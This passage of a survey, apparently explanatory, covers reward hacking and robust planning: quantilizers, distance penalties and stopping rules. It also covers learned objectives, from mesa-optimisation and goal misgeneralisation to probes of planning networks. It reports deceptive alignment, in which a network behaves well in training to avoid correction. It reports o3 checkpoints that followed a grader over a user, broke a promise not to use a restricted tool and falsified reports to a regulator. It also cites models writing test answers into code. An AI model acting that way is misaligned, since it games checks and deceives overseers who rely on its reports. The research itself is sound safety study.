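The left-hand version uses one set of weights for the whole route $\xi$. The right-hand version is more pessimistic because it takes the worst weights separately at each state $s_t$, and it was substantially more robust in their tests. They think this is because the sample is small. The left-hand version needs a single draw that gives every dangerous terrain a low reward, while the right-hand version can use a different draw for each terrain.

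The planner's choice also depends on what is scored as zero. Suppose route A beats route B by 10 under one sampled reward and loses by 1 under another. If B is scored as zero under both, A's worst score is −1 and the planner picks B. If A is scored as zero instead, B's worst score is −10 and the planner picks A. One option is to score the starting state as zero, which makes the robot stay where it is when it is uncertain. Scoring the average behaviour in the design environment as zero worked best, probably because the test maps resembled the design maps. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect the best choice of zero to vary with the situation.

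On test maps with 5% lava, the robot reliably avoided the lava when every terrain had its own feature. In a harder version, the robot received only 50 numbers for each square, and none of them stood for lava. The method still worked when the written reward was a linear function of those numbers. It did worse when the reward relied on a classifier whose only categories were dirt, grass and target, since the classifier could label lava as the target. These tests used small grids and simulated designers, so they don't show how well the formula describes the mistakes people make.

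Designers can also be cautious when they choose the reward. In *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2024) compute rewards that still work if the designer has somewhat misjudged how the planner will respond.

### Sampling from the top of a trusted distribution

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer, a rule that needs no list of alternative rewards. It starts from a trusted distribution $D$ over plans, ranks them by the proxy and picks at random from the top fraction $q$. For $D$, MIRI's *New paper* (2015) suggests using actions weighted by how likely a person is to take them. At $q = 1$ the quantilizer imitates $D$, and as $q$ approaches zero it picks the best-scoring plan that $D$ can produce.

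The guarantee takes two steps. The quantilizer gives no weight to plans below the cutoff, and it divides the probability of those above it by $q$ so that they add up to 1. No plan's probability $Q(a)$ is therefore more than $D(a)/q$. If $c(a) \ge 0$ is any harm that the proxy leaves out, then

$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac1q\sum_a D(a)\,c(a)$$

With $q = 0.01$, the expected harm is at most 100 times that of the trusted distribution, whatever the harm is. In the previous section's example, the scorer overrated the 1 in 10,000 plans that throw parcels over a fence. A maximiser always picks such a plan, while a 0.01-quantilizer does so 1% of the time.

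Best-of-n with 100 samples has the same bound, since it also makes no plan more than 100 times as likely. But the quantilizer gets the highest average proxy score possible under this bound, because it gives the top plans as much probability as the bound allows. Its choice outscores 99.5% of $D$ on average, compared with 99.0% for best-of-100.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, writes the true reward as the proxy plus a hidden part. If the hidden part is never positive and lowers the reward by at most $k$ on average under $D$, a quantilizer's average true reward is at least its average proxy score minus $k/q$. The table assumes normally distributed scores with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and $k = 0.01$.

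| $q$ | Average proxy score | Largest expected hidden cost | Guaranteed true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.01 | −0.01 |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 0.10 | 1.65 |
| 0.03 | 2.27 | 0.33 | 1.93 |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 1.00 | 1.67 |
| 0.001 | 3.37 | 10.00 | −6.63 |

The guarantee here is best at a $q$ of about 0.03. A designer who doesn't know $k$ sees only the proxy scores, which keep improving as $q$ falls. *Embedded Agency* makes this objection, warning that lowering $q$ appears to improve performance until a failure that may be sudden.

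No other rule has a better guarantee under these assumptions, but the result depends on the hidden part having an upper limit. Suppose half the plans in $D$ have a hidden benefit of 1,000 and the other half a hidden harm of 1,000. The average hidden benefit is zero, yet a 0.5-quantilizer might keep only the harmful half. If hidden benefits and harms are both unlimited, Carey proves that only pure imitation has any guarantee. If hidden harms are limited but benefits aren't, either imitation or full maximisation has the best guarantee.

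Carey also trained quantilizers to imitate the top-scoring fraction of human demonstrations in three games with faulty proxies. In one, the proxy was how far a one-legged hopper leaned forward, and a maximiser leaned forward and fell over. The quantilizers beat the maximiser in all three games. A 0.01-quantilizer did much better than plain imitation on the hopper, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse than plain imitation in the other two games, including pinball, the only game where the theorem's assumptions held. The quantilizers only approximated the rule and had little data, since the top 1% of the 380 pinball games is fewer than four games.

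A planner that quantilizes each action separately loses most of the protection. With $q = 0.5$ at each of 20 steps, a sequence of actions can become $2^{20}$, or about a million, times as likely as under the base distribution. Quantilizing whole plans or policies avoids this, and *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* gives a polynomial-time algorithm for a multi-step version. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) studies an agent with a fixed reward threshold and leaves open how it could adjust the threshold as it learns.

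### Staying where the reference policy goes

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, in *Correlated Proxies*, replace the hard cap with a penalty. They argue that designers choose a proxy because it correlates with the goal in ordinary behaviour. In normal traffic, for instance, journeys are shorter when average speed is higher. They call a proxy $r$-correlated if it has a positive correlation $r$ with the true reward over the states and actions that a reference policy visits. They define reward hacking as optimising such a proxy and getting a policy that earns less true reward than the reference policy. In their traffic simulator, self-driving cars that maximised average speed blocked the on-ramps, so highway traffic sped up while cars on the ramps stood still.

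Let $\mu(s,a)$ be the share of its time that a policy spends taking action $a$ in state $s$, with later steps counting for less. The distance from the reference policy is the square root of

$$\chi^2 = \sum_{s,a}\frac{\left(\mu_\pi(s,a)-\mu_{ref}(s,a)\right)^2}{\mu_{ref}(s,a)}$$

Write $\Delta_{proxy}$ and $\Delta_{true}$ for the changes in average reward per step, each in standard deviations under the reference policy. Provided that the new policy never does anything the reference policy never does,

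$$\Delta_{true} \ge \frac1r\left(\Delta_{proxy} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

The proof uses the same inequality as Bakshi and Bose's Lemma 1. When both rewards are measured in standard deviations from their reference averages, the proxy minus $r$ times the true reward has mean zero and variance $1-r^2$. Changing how often each state is visited can shift that mean by at most the standard deviation, $\sqrt{1-r^2}$, times the distance, $\sqrt{\chi^2}$, so $\Delta_{proxy} - r\Delta_{true}$ can't exceed $\sqrt{(1-r^2)\chi^2}$.

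If $r$ is 0.8 and a policy raises the proxy by 0.9 at a distance of 1, the true reward rises by at least 0.38. If another policy raises the proxy by 2 at a distance of 4, the lower bound is −0.5, so a gain is not guaranteed. The planner should therefore maximise the proxy minus a penalty proportional to the distance, with a smaller penalty for a better proxy.

Developers of language models usually penalise the KL divergence between the two policies' actions instead, but small changes in action can add up. In a simulated patient, giving slightly less insulin each time pushed blood glucose far outside the healthy range. KL divergence also penalises rare, extreme behaviour only lightly. In the heavy-tailed example of the previous section, the new policy's KL divergence was only 0.0003 nats, but its $\chi^2$ divergence was about 100 million.

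The table shows the true reward in five simulated tasks. The traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| | Traffic | Pandemic policy | Glucose control | Language model | Watering tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| Proxy, KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
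| Proxy, $\chi^2$ penalty on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 16.94 | 9.17 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – | 8.54 |

The $\chi^2$ penalty prevented reward hacking in every task. It achieved about 85% of the improvement that came from training on the true reward in traffic and glucose control, but only 11% in the pandemic task. These figures are for the best penalty strength, which Laidlaw and colleagues chose using the true reward. A designer without the true reward couldn't choose it that way, though the $\chi^2$ penalty worked over a wider range of strengths than the penalty on actions.

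Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, work out the exact worst case over all rewards that have correlation $r$ with the proxy. In the same units, the change in true reward is at least

$$r\,\Delta_{proxy} - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - \Delta_{proxy}^2}$$

For the two policies above, this gives 0.46 instead of 0.38 and −0.48 instead of −0.5. In five environments, policies trained on this objective had better worst-case returns than policies trained with the original penalty, which isn't surprising because the new method optimises that measure. They also had higher and steadier average returns over a wide range of correlations.

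### Stopping when the proxy rises too slowly

Karwowski and colleagues' geometric picture gives a rule for when to stop. Suppose the designer knows that the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most $\theta$. A step at angle $\alpha$ to the proxy can't lower any reward within $\theta$ of the proxy if $\alpha + \theta$ is at most 90 degrees. The search should therefore stop when the proxy's gain per unit of distance drops below $\sin\theta$ times its maximum.

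In the previous section's example, the proxy was $x + 0.5y$ and the true reward was $x - 0.5y$, where $x$ was the share of parcels delivered and $y$ the driving speed. The angle between them is 53 degrees and the proxy's steepest gain is 1.12 per unit, so the search should stop when the gain falls below 0.89. The gain stays at 1.12 until all the parcels are delivered, then drops to 0.5. The search therefore stops at that point, and the robot gets a true reward of 0.75 instead of the 0 it would get by fully maximizing the proxy.

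Karwowski and colleagues prove that if the proxy rises more and more slowly along the path, this stopping point has the best worst case of any point on it. In their generated problems, the rule prevented every fall in true reward, though most of the experiments showed no fall even without it. Stopping early lost an average of 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the kind and size of problem. In the delivery example, if fast driving were actually good and the true reward were $x + 0.3y$, stopping would earn 1.15 instead of 1.6.

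The rule fails if the designer's limit on the angle is too low. With any limit below about 27 degrees, the robot in the example speeds up to its maximum, as it would without the rule. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from a small number of expensive evaluations, such as expert judgements.

### When the caution is misplaced

All of these methods give up some reward when the proxy is good. A robot that avoids lava because it is unfamiliar will avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold for the same reason. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect the solution to be for the robot to ask its designer, so that it has to be cautious only until it gets an answer. Bakshi and Bose also used human judgement to decide how much caution is necessary, by calibrating the search on the planner's own proposals.

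Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, object that staying near a safe reference policy suppresses legitimate improvement along with hacking. In some cases, no penalty on distance from the reference makes the planner choose the legitimate improvement. Suppose an honest improvement scores 5 on the proxy at a distance of 4 from the reference policy, while an exploit scores 6 at a distance of 2. The exploit beats the improvement at every penalty strength, and a strong enough penalty makes the reference policy beat both.

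Opryshko and colleagues' alternative checks each surprising new experience before the system learns from it. It trains two temporary copies, one with the experience and one without, and scores both with the system's current estimate of future reward. If the copy trained with the experience scores lower, the system discards the experience. If the estimate is never off by more than $\varepsilon$, accepting an experience can make the resulting policy worse by at most $2\varepsilon$. In four grid worlds and three simulated robot tasks with built-in exploits, this method did about as well as training on the true reward, while the ordinary learners exploited the proxy reward. It needs no reference policy, but it needs initial data free of exploits. For the grid worlds, they collected these data in versions with the exploit removed.

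*Embedded Agency* asks where a trusted distribution is supposed to come from. Part of the answer is that the distribution doesn't have to be good in every case. A random apple from a large heap with one rotten apple is probably fine, even if nobody knows which one is rotten. Ordinary behaviour is also easier to check than the unusual plans that a strong search finds, but checking for rare harms takes a lot of data. If none of 380 recorded games is harmful, the true rate could still be as high as 0.8% at 95% confidence, and a 0.01-quantilizer could raise that to about 80%. Carey considers the guarantees very weak when the trusted distribution is a language model trained on human text, where $q$, the probability that a person would have written the prompt, is tiny.

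Worst-case planning also can't protect against an error shared by every reward under consideration. If the lava robot's features were the red, green and blue values of each square, probably no weighted sum of them would match what Alice wants, and a disastrous route could still score well even under the sampled reward that rates it lowest. Taking the minimum over several value functions fails in the same way when they all share an error. Quantilizers and distance penalties work better here because their bounds apply even to errors that nobody has thought of. But they don't help if the reference behaviour already does the harm, as when a robot learns from couriers who throw parcels over fences and treats that as normal.

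A cautious planner might also hand its task to one that isn't cautious. MIRI replies that a quantilizer will rarely do this if the trusted distribution rarely does. If one in a million actions drawn from that distribution hands control to a maximiser, a 0.01-quantilizer does so at most once in 10,000 decisions. But *Embedded Agency* points out that a quantilizer has no particular reason to keep the quantilizing rule when it improves itself or builds a successor.

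## Planners whose internal objective came from training

In most of the planners described so far, a designer either chose the internal objective or trained a scorer and gave it to the planner. The objective can also form inside the system during training, as the system learns to act.

### Plans judged by a learned value function

AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. Its network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and a value $v$ between −1 for a loss and 1 for a win. During training, the program explores 800 paths before each move. Each path stops at the first position the program hasn't examined yet, and the program records $v$ there. If the path reaches the end of the game, the program records the real result instead. A move's score is the average of the values recorded on paths that start with it, so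 in the opening the program compares moves almost entirely by its own estimates.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues that an agent like this plans according to its value function rather than the reward that trained it. He expects the same of future general AI, because a learned value function can score anything the agent can imagine, including vague ideas that no outside reward function could score, such as inventing a new kind of microscope.

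The usual reply is that more training brings the planner's internal reward closer to the reward it is scored on, and Byrnes agrees that it can, depending on the algorithm and the environment. AlphaZero's training, for example, reduces $(z - v(s))^2$, where $v(s)$ is the predicted value of position $s$ and $z$ is the result of the game, so an inaccurate value moves towards the results that follow. But suppose an agent values three plans at 5, 4 and 2, when they are really worth 5, 4 and 10. It picks the first plan every time, receives the 5 it expected and never learns that the third is better. Trying an overrated plan corrects its value, unless trying it does permanent damage. Occasional random choices would reveal the third plan in a small problem, but Byrnes is thinking of a world that keeps changing and has far too many possible actions to explore, many of which can't be undone.

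Even in Go, where the rules never change and a program can play millions of games, a planner's learned objective doesn't fully match the reward it is scored on. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes an opponent trained against KataGo, an open program built on AlphaZero's design. The opponent won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although it didn't play Go well in general. It led KataGo to build a ring of stones and then captured the ring, a danger that KataGo's estimates reflected too late. The weakness persisted in versions of KataGo that had been trained against the attack. KataGo's estimates are excellent in ordinary games, but these failures show that training on the right reward can still leave large errors in positions that self-play rarely reaches.

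### When the search is learned too

AlphaZero's designers wrote its search procedure. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, ask what happens if a network learns to search. They call such a network a mesa-optimiser and its internal objective a mesa-objective. By their definition, an optimiser searches through possible outputs, plans or policies for ones that score well on an objective represented explicitly inside it. Their argument has four premises:

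1. Training can produce a network that searches in this way.
2. The network compares plans by a criterion stored in its own parameters, and this criterion is not the training reward.
3. Training shapes the criterion only through the network's behaviour in the situations that training covers.
4. Two criteria that recommend the same behaviour in those situations can recommend different behaviour elsewhere.

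If all four hold, a network can do well throughout training and then search competently for something nobody wanted.

Hubinger and colleagues support the first premise by pointing out that search is compact. A short procedure that works out a response can replace a huge store of separate responses and handle situations the store doesn't cover. They also explain why search might not develop. It takes computation at every decision, so training that penalises slow answers favours quick rules, which are enough if the tasks vary little.

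The second premise follows from how training works. The reward function is a program outside the network, and training uses its output to adjust the network's parameters. The network may end up containing an accurate copy of the reward function, but training does not copy it there directly.

For the third, let $D$ be the situations that occur in training. Training looks for parameters $\theta$ that maximise

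$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D}\left[R_E(s,\pi_\theta(s))\right]$$

where $\pi_\theta(s)$ is what the network does in situation $s$. Two networks that act alike throughout $D$ get exactly the same score, whatever their reasons for acting.

Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a cleaning robot whose internal objective is the amount of dust in its vacuum cleaner. In training, the best way to collect dust is to clean the floor, but in a home with a potted plant, vacuuming the soil may collect more.

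The argument shows that the objectives can differ, but not how often they will. Many criteria fit the same training behaviour, and training is more likely to produce some than others. If the intended criterion is also the simplest for the network to represent, training may usually find it, but the premises don't establish whether it is the simplest.

Hubinger and colleagues' most worrying case is deceptive alignment, in which a network with a different objective behaves well in training so that the objective isn't trained away. The network must have an objective that extends beyond the current episode, understand that training could change that objective, and expect training to stop eventually. Such a network would score perfectly while it believed it was in training.

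### Running past the coin

A trained agent can pursue the wrong goal without doing any search. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on CoinRun, a platform game in which the player starts on the left, avoids obstacles and monsters, and earns a reward for touching a coin. The coin was at the far right in all 100,000 randomly generated training levels. When they moved the coin to random places, the agents generally ignored it. They still jumped over the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, touching the coin only if it was in the way.

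"Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" describes agents trained on 100,000 game levels with the coin always on the right. In new levels with the coin elsewhere, agents kept their skills but ran right, past the coin. The paper calls this goal misgeneralisation and counts falls into pits separately, because those show a failure of skill. Other agents were trained with the coin in a random place in a small share of levels, starting at 2%, and they ran past the coin less often as that share rose. When the coin was always on the right, no training level rewarded getting the coin over going right, but at 2% about 2,000 levels did.

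CoinRun fits the third and fourth premises well, but it is not evidence for the first. The agent's network could be following a rule such as "move right, and jump when something is in the way" without comparing plans. Blocking the direct route would help show whether the agent plans, because a planner whose objective was to reach the right-hand wall would turn back to look for another route, while an agent with only the rule would keep running into the obstacle.

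The distinction matters for predicting failures because a planner with a misdirected objective can find new ways of pursuing it, while a misdirected rule can only repeat what it did in training, in places where that no longer helps.

### Evidence of planning inside networks

The clearest evidence for learned planning comes from Sokoban, the box-pushing puzzle. A wrong push can make a level unsolvable many moves later, so it is hard to play well by quick rules. In 2019, Guez and colleagues showed that a recurrent network, which carries an internal state from step to step, could learn the game from rewards alone, with no built-in world model or search procedure. The network solved more levels when made to wait a few steps before its first move, as one would expect if it used the time to plan.

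In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on this network, each of which predicts a single fact from the network's internal state. One probe predicted the direction from which the player would next step onto each square, if at all. Another predicted the direction in which the player would next push a box off each square. The researchers used these predictions to draw the network's planned route before it moved. The decoded routes became more accurate while the network waited.

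A probe can pick up information that the network never uses, so the researchers also changed the network's internal state. In levels with a short route and a long one, they added the probe's vectors to the state to erase the short route and write in the start of the long one. The network then usually took the long route, and did so far more often than with random vectors. The decoded plan therefore helps to cause the behaviour. The network seems to extend routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time, and to revise them when they don't work.

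Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues reached similar conclusions with a network of the same design in *Planning in a Recurrent Neural Network that Plays Sokoban* (2024). Changing the network's internal state along the directions found by their probes changed its later moves. They also found that it sometimes paces in circles before a difficult stretch, which gives it extra time to compute. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), Taufeeque and colleagues traced part of the mechanism. Some of the network's channels store the direction in which it will push a box from each square. Connections between the channels extend a path by one square at a time, so they contain part of a model of how moves change the board. When a path hits an obstacle, a negative signal travels back along it and removes its last few steps, which lets another path replace it.

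The evidence from chess supports look-ahead, which is a weaker claim than full search. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network of Leela Chess Zero, a strong open chess program, without its usual tree search, so that it chose a move in a single pass. They ran it on a puzzle and on a slightly altered version with a different solution, then copied its internal activity for one square from the altered run into the original. Copying the activity for the square where the player's second move would land disrupted the network's choice of first move unusually strongly. A simple probe could also predict that second move with 92% accuracy in positions where the network found a single best line.

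These experiments show that networks can represent future moves and use them to choose the current one. But the experiments used puzzles where looking ahead is especially useful, and they don't show that Leela's network compares many alternative lines.

None of the studies isolated an internal objective as Hubinger and colleagues define it, which is a separate criterion for scoring plans. In the Sokoban network, the goal of getting boxes onto targets seems to be partly built into where the paths start and end. Unlike Langosco and colleagues, the researchers also didn't test whether the network would pursue something else when the reward and a proxy for it no longer matched.

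Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) found something closer to a stored goal in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*. They studied one of Langosco and colleagues' networks, which had learned to find cheese in mazes where it was always in the top right part. Eleven of the network's channels tracked where the cheese was, and the researchers could partly control where the network went by editing them. But they found several goals that depended on the context, including reaching the top right corner, and no evidence that the network compared plans. These studies provide causal evidence for learned planning in one network and for an editable goal in another, but none showed both in the same network.

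### Alex Turner's objections

Alex Turner, a co-author of the maze study, had argued a year earlier that people often misdescribe what reward does. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Turner starts from the usual training rule for such networks. In its simplest form, it changes the parameters by

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\,(R-b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\tau)$$

where $\tau$ is what the network did, $R$ is the reward it got, $b$ is the reward it usually gets and $\alpha$ is the learning rate. The reward only scales the update. If the result was better than usual, the network becomes more likely to do the same again, through whichever of its computations produced the behaviour.

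In Turner's example, a robot gets a reward for putting rubbish in a bin, and the reward may strengthen a computation like "if there is rubbish in front of me, grab it". Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, calls any computation that influences what an AI does a "cognitive pattern". Reward can also strengthen a pattern like "do whatever raises my reward", but only if that pattern was already active and helped to produce the behaviour. Turner concludes that a trained agent won't pursue reward by default. It might know that pressing a certain button would give it a huge reward and still have no inclination to press it.

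Turner's argument doesn't cover planners like those in the earlier sections, which explicitly add up reward over imagined futures, because their designers made reward the target. It also doesn't rule out agents that learn to pursue reward. A language model is trained on a lot of text about training and grading before its own reinforcement learning begins, so it can already produce thoughts about the grader that reinforcement learning could strengthen. Whether that happens depends on how often such thoughts occur and how much extra reward they bring.

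In *Don't align agents to evaluations of plans*, also from 2022, Turner objects to designs in which one part of a system, the proposer, suggests plans and another, the grader, rates them. The proposer's goal is then to find plans that the grader rates highly. Every grader overrates some plans, and a capable proposer will look for those. Turner compares a child who values working hard with a child who values plans that a model of the mother would approve of. Only the second child gains by finding a plan that would fool the mother.

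One objection is that every planner needs some way of judging plans, so the child who values hard work will also make errors when estimating which plans involve it. Turner answers that this child has no reason to look for those errors, because realising that a plan only seemed to involve hard work would count against the plan. The child can also stop searching for plans once it has a good one.

The planners in earlier sections had no goal of fooling their scorers, but their search for the highest score still found plans that the scorers overrated. So an agent with good values can also be misled if it searches hard enough and trusts its first estimates. Turner's proposal helps to the extent that the agent searches moderately or notices when its estimates are doubtful. The maze study, which found several context-dependent goals, gives only indirect evidence that a trained agent would think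 this way.

### Do trained models pursue the grader's approval?

A model that does what its developers want and a model that does what its grader rewards behave identically when the grader rewards what the developers want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) creates cases where the two differ. It defines a model as reward-seeking if the model represents the grader and acts on beliefs about what the grader rewards. The grader may be a reward model in training, the scoring program of a test, or a monitor after release.

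In one example, a user asked a version of OpenAI's o3 for a random odd number, while a stray block of data in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even ones. The model reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4. Such reasoning is evidence of reward-seeking, but models can also seek reward without writing down their reasons. Telling a model what the grader rewards is also an unreliable test, because models sometimes recognise that they are being tested. Some answered that they should side with the user because graders would reward that.

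The researchers therefore changed the models' beliefs by further training. A language model wrote thousands of invented articles, memos and manuals describing a world in which, for example, OpenAI's graders reward list comprehensions (a compact way of building lists in the programming language Python) while users prefer loops. A copy of the model being tested then trained on these documents. A second copy trained on documents with the preferences swapped. If $f$ stands for list comprehensions, $G$ for the grader and $D$ for the other party, the measure is

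$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

The gap is how often the model uses comprehensions when it believes that the grader wants them and the other party doesn't, minus how often it uses them when it believes the reverse. It is 100 percentage points for a model that always follows the grader and zero for a model that ignores both.

The documents include a second party because in early trials, when they described only one party's wishes, models often inferred that everybody else wanted the same. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, read that EU law required comprehensions and concluded that the leadership must agree with EU law.

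The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, used three coding style choices with no right answer: comprehensions or loops, single or double quotation marks, and catching errors or letting the program stop. The grader's preferences conflicted with those of users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented EU law. The researchers expected the law to matter least. Each side of a conflict had about 4,600 documents, which described what the parties wanted but never how an AI behaved, so that the model couldn't imitate an AI in the text.

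They applied the test to several checkpoints (versions saved during training) from an o3 training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. The grader gap, averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, rose from the early checkpoints to the late ones. The gaps between pairs of other parties stayed comparatively flat, so the model hadn't just become generally more obedient. The strength of the trend varied between tasks.

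Another test looked at honesty instead of style choices. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then found it couldn't complete its task without the tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task and the leadership wants honesty | Believes the reverse | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
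| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint already broke its promise about 87% of the time before the extra training, so the documents about a grader that rewards finishing the task didn't make it less honest. Training it on the opposite belief nearly stopped it breaking promises, even though it also believed that OpenAI's leadership wanted the task finished at all costs. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents lowered the rate well below where it started, possibly because they all drew attention to honesty. The pattern was the same in a second test, where the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator.

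The researchers checked the method on models whose leanings they knew. They trained three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open model, each to please a different party: the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On a set of short Python tasks, each copy sided with the party it had learned to please. They also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on tests. In the one based on gpt-oss-120b, the grader gap on comprehensions rose from 33 points to 86. The gap changed far less in the other, based on Kimi K2.5, which matched Redwood's judgement that this model had learned cheating less thoroughly.

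These results count against a strong reading of Turner's claim, on which trained models don't come to care about reward. On some tasks, the late checkpoint's behaviour depended heavily on what it believed would be rewarded. The results fit a more careful reading, since the early checkpoint showed much less of this dependence and nothing guarantees that a model will develop it. Turner also wrote about agents that value reward for its own sake. Højmark and colleagues don't try to distinguish these agents from models that seek the grader's approval to protect some other objective.

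The experiment supports the third and fourth premises of Hubinger and colleagues' argument in a modern language model. Two motives that could produce the same behaviour in training led to different behaviour once beliefs about the grader changed. The experiment doesn't test whether the model searches over plans. A reader commenting on *Physics of RL*, a theoretical post about how reward-seeking develops, distinguishes whether an AI plans ahead from whether it treats the grading process as something it can influence. All four combinations are possible. For example, an AI could drift into tampering with its reward through many small reinforced steps, without planning any of it, or it could plan carefully to maximise a badly written reward and never think of changing how the reward is calculated.

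Højmark and colleagues also cite internal evidence of the grader's role. Anthropic's report on its model Claude Fable 5 describes an internal representation of the grader. When Anthropic's researchers steered the model's activity against that representation, the model's behaviour changed and it earned less reward in training. This is closer to finding a component of an internal objective than anything in the Sokoban studies, but it doesn't show how the model uses the representation to choose between plans.

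Reward is also only one of several objectives such a model might have. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that other motives close to reward-seeking are at least as plausible and carry different risks. *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, also from Redwood Research, gives examples from current models, including writing expected test answers directly into code and playing down problems. It describes this behaviour as still somewhat incoherent, which is some reason not to infer a single fixed objective from it.

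### Why more varied training might favour reward-seeking

*Physics of RL* offers a simple model of when reward-seeking wins out over skills that are specific to one task. Suppose a model reasons about the grader in a share $p$ of its attempts, earning $R_1$ on average when it does and $R_0$ when it doesn't. Its average reward is $pR_1 + (1-p)R_0$. If training adjusts the log-odds of $p$ in the direction that raises this average, the push is

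$$p\,(1-p)\,(R_1-R_0)$$

With a reward advantage of 0.2, the push is about 0.002 when $p$ is 1% and 0.05 when $p$ is 50%. A rare way of thinking therefore spreads slowly at first even if it brings extra reward, and it doesn't spread at all if it brings none.

In the full model, both reward-seeking and task-specific skill improve with practice. In a single environment, reward-seeking can win if it starts out better and the task-specific skill doesn't catch up too quickly, or if it improves fast enough to overtake. With many environments, the outcome also depends on how much learning in one carries over to the others. Suppose 10% of each push towards reward-seeking carries over to every other environment, while task-specific skills don't carry over. With 100 environments, reward-seeking then gets $1 + 99 \times 0.1 = 10.9$ times the push it would get from one environment alone.

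In the simulations, more varied training could make up for a lower starting probability of reward-seeking, and the number of environments needed roughly followed a power law. This result assumes that reward-seeking earns more on average and carries over at least as well as task-specific skills. The simulations also treat reward-seeking and task-specific skills as entirely separate, though a model that seeks a grader's approval still has to be able to write code. One reader objected that the simulations leave out the burden of learning and keeping a skill. Another suggested that context-specific motives may sometimes make the best strategies easier to find, in which case reward-seeking would have no advantage.

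Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and others, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, develops a more general framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. It measures the separate pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning, and the researchers verified it in experiments with several models and training set-ups. They argue that knowing which pressures make misaligned traits more common is crucial for designing remedies that address the root cause.

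The simple model in *Physics of RL* supports Turner's view that training strengthens patterns an AI model already has, and that reward doesn't automatically become the AI model's goal. But if its assumptions hold, it also gives a reason to expect reward-seeking to spread as developers train on more kinds of task. Adding varied levels fixed the problem in CoinRun because it separated the coin from the right-hand wall. Variety works less well against reward-seeking, since an AI model that correctly predicts how it will be graded scores well however varied the tasks are.

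The o3 result may not hold for other models. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the test on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after its reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, and did not find the effect. The toy model would allow for this if Olmo's training was shorter or less varied than o3's, or if Olmo rarely reasoned about graders to begin with. *Physics of RL* proposes testing this by giving one model a known tendency to reason about reward, training copies of it on different numbers of environments, and seeing in which copies the tendency takes over.
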